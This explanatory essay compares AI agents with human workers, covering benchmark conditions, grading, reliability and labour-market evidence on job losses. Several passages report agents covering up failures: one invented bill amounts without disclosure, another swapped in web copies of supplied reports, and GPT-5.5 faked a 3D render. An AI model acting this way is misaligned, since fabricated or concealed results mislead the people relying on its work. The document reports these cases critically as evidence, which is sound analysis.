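Even when a test uses a suitable worker, its conditions can determine whether the worker or the AI does better. *HumanVQA* compared people with 20 AI models on 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them. The models and the questions were the same both times, so a report could accurately say either that most of these models beat people or that most of them don't.

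### Ability and test conditions

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a creature or machine knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies who drop their toys may seem to know nothing about gravity, but they stare longer than usual at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm that poor performance reflects a lack of competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one sign language instead, and it still didn't learn the grammar.

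Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, such as by blurring its pictures as the human eye does. They can give people the machine's limits. For example, when people had to choose from a short list of labels for a meaningless pattern, they tended to pick "crossword puzzle", the same seemingly absurd label that an image-recognition system had given it. Or they can give each side a different task that tests the same ability, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

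Firestone wants to know whether machines and human minds work alike, while an employer wants to know how well an agent would do the job. For the employer's question, a test condition is fair if it would also hold at work, so equal conditions aren't always fair. If an agent can read 500 invoices in a minute, slowing it down to an accounts assistant's speed would make the comparison less useful. If it fails because the test computer lacks the accounting software that the wholesaler already owns, the failure is poor evidence of how it would do in the office.

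Comparisons can overrate people as well as underrate them. Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Some researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much sitting on the lap might help. Buckner argues that critics of AI make a similar mistake when they object that its decisions are opaque, since people are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. A manager makes the same mistake if she rejects an agent for its errors while comparing it with an imagined assistant who makes none.

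Other comparisons put people in conditions where they are bound to look bad. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 answered 195 questions that doctors had already answered on Reddit. Raters considered 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. The doctors were writing to strangers, presumably in their spare time, so the study is weak evidence about the advice they give their own patients.

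### Who gains from each mismatch

A complete brief favours AI because it doesn't test an employee's skill at working out what the manager wants. The wording matters too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rewrote each instruction in five equivalent ways, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Many of the 15 models they tested performed differently when the wording changed, although most coped well with technical faults such as a failed connection. A tester who keeps adjusting the wording until the agent succeeds therefore overstates how well it would perform at work, where colleagues won't keep rewording their requests.

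Setting a test in an unfamiliar company also favours AI, because it removes the advantage an employee gains from working there for years. So does giving the agent the authority to act from the start. In their review of AI tests, Barres and colleagues point out that this authority is a common assumption, whereas employees often need someone's approval. Background knowledge can favour people instead, as in GDPval, where professionals did tasks they had written themselves.

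Missing tools hurt whichever side would normally have them. The agents in the Remote Labor Index couldn't use Photoshop, which favoured the freelancers. In *HumanVQA*, people saw the pictures at a fixed size, whereas an office worker would have zoomed in. On one question about a small detail, 13 of 14 models that can write answers were right, while at most two of five people were right in any condition.

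A tight time limit favours AI, and the 80-millisecond pictures are an extreme example. In CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues kept computing speed from affecting the result by counting every turn as 30 simulated seconds, however fast the model was. An agent that missed a deadline had therefore done things in the wrong order or made a poor decision. An employer who values speed can measure it separately.

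Extra attempts favour AI if only the best one counts. In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of each deliverable and another copy of GPT-5 choose which to submit. A company could do the same, but the professionals did not choose from four finished versions of their own work.

The number of attempts can change which AI looks best. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task in software they hadn't seen before. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did on 36. But Astra got full marks all five times on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did on 9. A company would therefore prefer Opus 5.5 if it has somebody to check several attempts, and Astra if it needs the first attempt to be right.

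Leaving out feedback probably favours AI when both sides are new to the work, because an employee would remember last month's corrections. But it favours people if their finished version already reflects a client's comments and the agent's doesn't. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index partly makes up for this, although it lacks the client's own knowledge of what they wanted.

An agent that can't ask questions is at a disadvantage against an employee who can. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A simulated customer starts with an incomplete request and gives the remaining facts only if the agent asks. This makes the conditions closer to a real support job, though the simulated customers are always cooperative and never change their minds.

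### How people and agents did the same sixteen tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents work as well as what they produce. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a logo. For each task, they hired three people through Upwork and recorded their screens, clicks and typing. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

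The researchers used an AI model to group the clicks and keystrokes into larger steps, such as cleaning the data, so they could match one worker's steps with another's. People and agents shared 83% of their steps, and almost always did them in the same order. But people worked in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos.

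On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, not counting the time spent checking the results.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some agents covered up their failures. One couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies. These agents date from 2025, so their success rates are out of date, but cover-ups still happened in 2026, when GPT-5.5 faked the bathroom picture.

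One failure illustrates Firestone's distinction. Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find its way through the folders to the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The original score of zero didn't reflect this ability, which an employer could have used, but it was still fair for an employer who wanted an agent to do the whole task, including finding the files.

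The conditions weren't equal in every respect. People could use any software, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI tools, so their results partly reflect AI's work. People who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task took 17.7% longer, largely because they had to check and repair the result. They may also have been less skilled to begin with.

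Computer programs marked the work against set requirements, so people probably got no credit for doing more than the brief asked. Two of the three people who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while all the agents' versions worked only on laptops. A client could reasonably value that extra work or consider it a waste of time.

### AI graders

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many testers use AI graders instead. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index. It built an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It then set the grader's strictness so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human judges had.

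With the same setting, the grader was far too generous to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models correctly, placing both of these well above the older ones, so it could still help track which models are improving. But an employer who relied on the grader would think GPT-5.5 could do nearly three times as many projects as it really can.

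The Center for AI Safety blames the grader's weakness at using professional software. To judge a 3D model properly, the grader has to open the project and look at the object from several sides. GPT-5.5's fake bathroom was convincing as a picture, and only someone who opened the 3D file would find the misshapen block. An AI grader therefore misses these failures because of the same weakness that causes them. The setting chosen for the older models probably worked because their faults were easier to see.

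A grader can produce an error this large without being wrong very often. Out of 240 projects, human judges accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while the AI grader accepted 43. The AI grader must have wrongly accepted at least 28 of the 225 unacceptable deliverables, or about 12%. Because nearly all the work was unacceptable, even that error rate produced more wrong acceptances than the 15 deliverables that deserved to pass.

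OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with experts less often about the work of strong OpenAI models. The grader runs on GPT-5, and they cite earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own answers. If a company uses a developer's model to choose between that developer's agent and a person, the choice may therefore be biased towards the agent.

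AI graders do much better when they have a written list of what to check, as in APEX-Agents, where the grader nearly always agreed with experts. Barres and colleagues withheld the requirements from five models grading simulated working days in CoworkerBench, and four of the models missed more than half of the failed days. An AI grader can check whether the agent offered an advertiser a slot without approval, but it may overlook this if the need for approval isn't listed.

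The requirements also have to be fair. In CoworkerBench, each one must be something the agent could have found out and could have done. The researchers checked that an ideal working day met the requirements and that about seven deliberately flawed versions of each task did not. In τ-bench, a well-known customer service test, earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks, so the full test had made AI look worse than it was.

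### Human judges

Expert judges in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, while two judges tossing coins would agree half the time. If every comparison had one right verdict and judges made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean that each judge was right about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three judges would be right about 92% of the time, so a company running its own comparison would get much more reliable verdicts by asking three people instead of one.

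Adding judges doesn't correct for a preference they all share. In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won more often than GPT-5. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Appearance is part of the job when making a slide deck for a client, but in a reconciliation, neat formatting can make a wrong figure look more trustworthy.

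Length may also sway judges. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length. Persuading people is different from being graded by them, but a judge with an hour to compare two reports could easily mistake the longer one for the more thorough one.

Judges can sometimes recognise AI work by its style, even when the author's name is hidden. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person. A judge who recognises AI work might mark it down out of dislike or be more forgiving, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Testers could measure it by asking judges to guess which version came from AI, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those of the others.

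### What an average hides

If an agent succeeds nine times in ten and its failures are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth has the same average success rate. Every result from the first agent needs checking, but an employer can give the second agent's tenth kind of task to a person and trust the agent with the other nine.

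Agents with similar average success rates can differ widely in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4%, but Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% for Kimi K3. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were in CoworkerBench. This makes Opus 5 easier to use than its average suggests. However, many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records, so a manager who looked only for error messages would have missed those failures.

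When a test is repeated, individual results can change a lot while the average stays almost the same. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once over five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. It failed some tasks it had originally passed and passed some it had originally failed, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

Rabanser and colleagues found that AI models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. They tested the models on customer service and general assistant tasks, and checked whether results stayed the same across repeated runs, small changes in conditions and rewording. Reliability improved more in customer service, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus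 4.7. Better models are now available, but GPT-6.2 Astra's inconsistent results on CoworkerBench suggest that the problem remains.

Unreliable agents would be much less trouble if they could flag their own failures, because staff could then check only the flagged work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with five OpenAI models on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32%. More importantly, none appeared better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Even if an agent reported 93% confidence every time, matching its average success rate, staff still couldn't use that figure to decide which work to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better at stating their overall chance of success, but have improved at identifying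 their own failures only in customer service.

Averages also don't show how much each failure costs. In an invented example, workers make a mistake in 4% of cases at an average cost of $500, while AI makes one in 2% of cases at an average cost of $5,000. The AI makes mistakes half as often, but its expected loss is $100 per case (0.02 × $5,000), five times the workers' $20 (0.04 × $500). Its error rate would have to fall to 0.4% for the losses to be equal.

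Real costs may be distributed just as unevenly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The researchers still kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get an excellent average.

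Rare severe errors are hard to detect in a test of ordinary size. An agent that makes a severe error in 0.4% of tasks has a 41% chance of completing 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's published set, without making any. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.4%, a tester would need about 750 tasks in a row without a severe error.

### Employees make mistakes too

Hardly any employer has measured its staff this strictly. The wholesaler doesn't know how often its accounts assistant makes a $5,000 mistake, and hasn't watched her do 750 reconciliations. She gets tired, and she may quietly correct an error or hide it, as Crabill tried to do when he blamed an intern. An employer that requires an agent to succeed 20 times out of 20, and assumes the assistant would, repeats the mistake Buckner described. The professionals who tried CoworkerBench also fell short of its standard.

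A person's consistency is also harder to measure than an agent's. An agent can start the same task 20 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, but the assistant would remember her previous answers. Testers would have to give her similar tasks or compare several assistants on the same one. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that rigorous comparisons on the same task help researchers make accurate claims about how well machines do. Without such a comparison, a manager who learns that an agent fails 10% of the time can't tell whether that is a reason to keep the assistant or to replace her.

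There are still good reasons to worry more about an agent's errors than a person's. Four human assistants are unlikely to all misunderstand a new tax rule in the same way at once, but one agent could apply its misunderstanding to every account before anybody noticed. How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable on its own.

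### A checklist for a fair comparison

Some published standards already cover parts of a fair comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks testers to report important differences between the AI's test and the human one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test and reporting the frequency and severity of errors instead of a single combined score. A manager comparing an agent with her staff could check that:

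1. Both sides have the brief, files, background knowledge and tools that they would have at work.
2. The testers report any difference in time, attempts, feedback or freedom to ask questions, and whom it favours.
3. At least three people judge each deliverable without knowing who made it, and the testers check whether they could guess.
4. If an AI grader marks the work, people re-mark a sample that includes the newest model's work.
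5. The agent does each task several times, and the results include the share of tasks it gets right every time.
6. The testers count both sides' errors and estimate what each would cost.
7. Time and cost include checking the work and redoing the failures.
8. The company decides what result would be good enough before it sees the scores.

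## From matching tasks to losing jobs

Even when an agent does certain tasks as well as employees in a fair comparison, the number of jobs an employer can cut also depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work, whether customers want more work done, and whether fewer people can handle the remaining tasks. The clearest sign of job losses in US employment data so far is that companies have hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

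### A team of ten

Suppose a company's customer support team has ten people who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. AI takes over tasks that fill 240 of those hours, or 60%. Staff then spend a quarter of that time, 60 hours, checking the AI's work. That frees 180 hours, or 45% of the team's time.

The other 220 hours amount to 5.5 full-time jobs, so the company could produce the same output as before with five full-time employees and one half-time employee.

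It could also keep all ten people and serve more customers. The same work now takes 55% of the hours, so ten people could do about 1.8 times as much (1/0.55). If the company has only 30% more work for them, it needs 7.15 posts. In general, a team of *N* people will need

*N* × (1 − *s*(1 − *c*)) × (1 + *g*)

posts, where *s* is the share of hours that AI takes over, *c* is the share of the saving that goes on checking, and *g* is the growth in output.

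The formula assumes that fewer people can share the remaining tasks. If the ten employees, who each have 22 hours of work left, answer customers in different languages, the Portuguese speaker can't take over from the Finnish speaker. The company could reduce everyone's hours, but it couldn't dismiss anybody without dropping a language. Busy periods also limit cuts. If the team needs eight people on the phones every Monday morning, the company has to keep eight people even if they have free time on Thursdays.

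The time spent checking also makes a big difference. If checking takes up half of the time saved, the team needs seven posts for the same output. The calculation that includes reviewing and redoing GDPval tasks puts the time saved at about 11% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-5.5. If those savings applied to 60% of this team's hours, GPT-5 would free less than one post and GPT-5.5 would free 3.4.

Whether output grows depends on demand. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm will dismiss nine workers. If lower prices attract enough new customers, it will hire more people. Imas puts the dividing line at the point where sales rise by the same percentage that prices fall.

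That line is too optimistic when wages are only part of the price. If wages make up half the price, cutting the support team's hours by 45% lowers it by at most 23%, but customers would have to buy 82% more to keep all ten people busy. Demand for some work hardly responds to cost. A wholesaler won't reconcile its bank statement more often because it has become cheaper to do so, although an accounting firm might win new clients by charging less.

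Cash machines are a well-known case in which demand protected jobs. Schickling (2026), chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, writes that the machines somewhat reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. But they also made branches cheaper to run, so the overall effect on tellers' jobs was milder than many had feared.

### Bottlenecks

Some economists argue that workers can become more valuable when AI takes over part of their job. They draw on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed a space shuttle. The model calculates the value of the whole by multiplying the quality of every task, so one badly done task can ruin the value of the others.

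Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to automation. In the version that Imas sets out, a worker divides her time equally among *n* tasks and does each with quality *q*, so her output is *q*^*n*. AI then takes over *k* of the tasks and does them with quality *θ*. The worker spends all her time on the others, and their quality rises in proportion to the time she gives them. Output becomes

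*θ*^*k* × (*q* × *n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

If AI takes over three of a worker's five tasks, she has 2.5 times as long for each of the other two. If the AI does its tasks as well as she did, output is 6.25 times as high as before (2.5²). Output would stay the same even if the AI did its tasks only 54% as well. She is now worth more to her employer, and her pay may rise, although AI does most of her old job.

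Those figures depend on quality rising in proportion to the time spent, which is often unrealistic. A lawyer with a free afternoon may find a better argument, but a support worker who has already resolved a complaint can't do much more by staying on the phone. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining work, the employer has spare staff hours and a reason to cut jobs.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because the scores add up tasks as if each were separate. Their model also implies that a firm may automate several tasks at once even if AI has improved gradually, because automating one task changes how much the firm gains by automating the next.

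Imas adds that a company has little reason to spend $10 million on automating one task if the employee still has nineteen others to do, but if it is the last task, the company can save the whole salary. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that consultants could become steadily more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. If that is right, stable employment today is weak evidence about what will happen when AI can do the last few tasks.

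AI is also improving at the tasks that currently hold it back. In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives the example of preparing for a podcast. Once AI writes better questions than the staff do, the difficult part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Ho thinks the difficult part can keep shifting like this for surprisingly long, but expects AI to overcome the last bottlenecks eventually.

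Fortune (2026) reports that in the economist Pascual Restrepo's theory of the long run, computers eventually do all the work that is essential for economic growth, such as producing energy and advancing science. Under this theory, people do work that the economy could grow without, including customer support and design, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. At present, however, companies report the most replacement in customer support.

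Gans reports a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. To keep the whole team of ten busy, demand for their output would have to triple if they still spent a quarter of the time saved on checking the AI's work, and grow tenfold if no checking were needed. The bottleneck argument therefore helps explain why job losses lag behind test scores, but it is weaker evidence that they won't happen.

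### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news report on the count. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

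Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510. More than half of the drop came from government, which had announced far more cuts in 2025. AI's share of the total would therefore have risen even without any increase in AI layoffs.

The monthly figures also vary widely. *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026) reports that AI was the most cited reason for cuts in May. In October, employers attributed only about 1,300 cuts to AI, and in November 16 times as many. AI's ability to replace people can't have improved that much in a month, so a few large announcements probably account for much of the change.

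Employers decide whether to mention AI when they explain job cuts, and some have reasons to exaggerate its role. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer workers, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so it may also have been undoing several years of rapid hiring.

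Companies seem less willing to blame AI for layoffs on official forms. In New York, more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the first year, and none of the notices cited AI, according to an article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

In November the companies citing AI in plans to cut jobs included insurers and makers of consumer products, not just technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This could mean AI is now replacing people in more industries, but some of these plans involve other kinds of automation and will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its manufacturing and distribution workforce by 2030, and robots may have more to do with that than AI agents.

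An announcement that blames AI for job cuts would be more convincing if it identified the tasks AI has taken over. Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour data company Lightcast both say an employer's plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

The count also misses some displacement. It excludes vacancies that companies leave unfilled, which is how Klarna says it did most of its shrinking, and small employers rarely announce cuts. But even if AI caused all 142,393 announced cuts attributed to it, they would be less than 1% of layoffs and discharges over the eleven months, because US employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month.

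Asking workers gives a much larger number. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That would be nearly five million of the roughly 160 million US workers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted 214,218 AI-attributed cuts over the same years.

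Both figures are poor estimates of displacement. The 3% represents fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why they lost their jobs. Three times as many said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way, but they may also be mistaken about AI's role.

Total employment is no better as a quick check on layoff announcements. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Those totals cover all hiring and firing, and many of the cuts companies announced in November will happen later.

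### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records show who has a job without relying on anyone's explanation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 edition covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

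Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace:

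1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no evidence of widespread job displacement.

The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Most of it would therefore not show up in layoff counts, whatever reasons employers gave for the layoffs.

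The 19% is a gap between employment in exposed occupations and employment in other occupations, not the share of these young workers who are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, but everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

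This may explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reach a more reassuring result. Using a US government survey, they found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

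A graduate who hoped to become a software developer but took a job in a shop would count as employed in this survey. In the ADP data, the same graduate would not appear among workers in exposed occupations. Both results could therefore be right, and the main harm to young people might be that they get worse jobs than they expected.

Home health aides do mostly physical and personal work, and in the ADP data their employment pattern is the opposite of that for developers and support staff. The youngest aides have seen larger employment gains than older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October.

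Critics argue that AI arrived too late to have started this decline. Two economists at Google observed that the industries most exposed to AI began cutting back on hiring six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to grow. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses said they planned to use AI in the next six months. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the later fall in hiring could be a return to normal.

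Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer parts of this well. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation. By November 2022, exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it.

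Their other checks give less support to the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. This could mean the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, or that AI is particularly good at the work graduates do. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT existed.

It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the whole country. The sample overrepresents large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the new edition, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

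They don't claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the 19% gap, because interest rates alone would not easily account for a decline that is still growing in 2026 and is concentrated among the young. But AI's effect could be much smaller than the full 19%.

Other researchers have compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger as also finding a decline in junior employment. This method has its own weakness, because companies choose whether to adopt AI. A company already planning to hire fewer juniors might buy AI tools for that reason.

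### Delegating tasks or working alongside AI

The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mainly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew this distinction from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O\*NET and classifies how people use it.

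The index classifies a conversation as automation when Claude does the task and the person contributes little beyond instructions or error messages. It classifies a conversation as augmentation when the person works on the task with Claude, for example by revising a draft with it or asking it for an explanation. In the first edition, from February 2025, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation.

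By the September 2025 edition, the share of conversations in which people handed over whole tasks with minimal interaction had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Such automation accounted for 77% of use by businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software. That is unsurprising, since a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices has no person in the conversation to work with.

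The index doesn't track what happens after a conversation ends. If an accounts assistant asks Claude for a complete reconciliation, the conversation counts as automation even if she then spends two hours correcting the result, while a conversation in which she discusses every line with Claude counts as augmentation even if her employer later finds that it needs one fewer assistant. The index also covers only Claude, so it may be a poor guide to how people use other companies' models.

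### Hours, occupations and freelance work

Danish records let researchers link workers' AI use to their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as software development, accounting and customer support, in late 2023 and 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and also compared workers whose employers had different AI policies.

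They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. In a team of ten, that would free less than a third of one person's working time, so it would be surprising if it had led to many job cuts.

The Danish study is stronger evidence about cause than the US payroll study because it has data on who used AI. But it mainly follows people who already had jobs, while the US decline comes from people companies didn't hire. The Danish workers were also using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less unaided than today's agents.

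In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption across the whole US workforce in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed over that period with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the internet's early years, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

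Such a broad measure could easily miss the decline among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the US workforce. If half of them would normally work in exposed occupations and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, the loss would affect less than 1% of all workers.

Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients buy one task at a time and can stop without firing anyone. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, compares Upwork freelancers whose work ChatGPT could affect, such as writers, with freelancers in less affected fields. After ChatGPT came out, the affected freelancers got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month.

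*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, reports a much larger figure. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for freelance writing and coding fell by 21% relative to advertisements for work that AI was less able to do.

These two results can both be true, because Hui and colleagues tracked work won by individual freelancers, while Demirci and colleagues counted new advertisements. If some freelancers leave the market when advertisements fall, those who stay can keep most of their work. Neither result shows how many tasks clients gave to AI, since some clients may have decided they no longer needed the work.

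Both freelance studies cover the period when ChatGPT was new. Agents can now do much more, although they still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are separated by what they measure:

| Source | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count, in Blumenfeld | Cuts that employers announce | Vacancies left unfilled and cuts at small firms |
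| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment by age and occupation | Whether people not hired found other work |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates | Graduates in worse jobs than they wanted |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours of people in work | People whom nobody hired |
| Yale Budget Lab | The national mix of occupations | Changes that affect a small age group |
| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers' jobs and earnings | Freelancers who left, and effects on employees |

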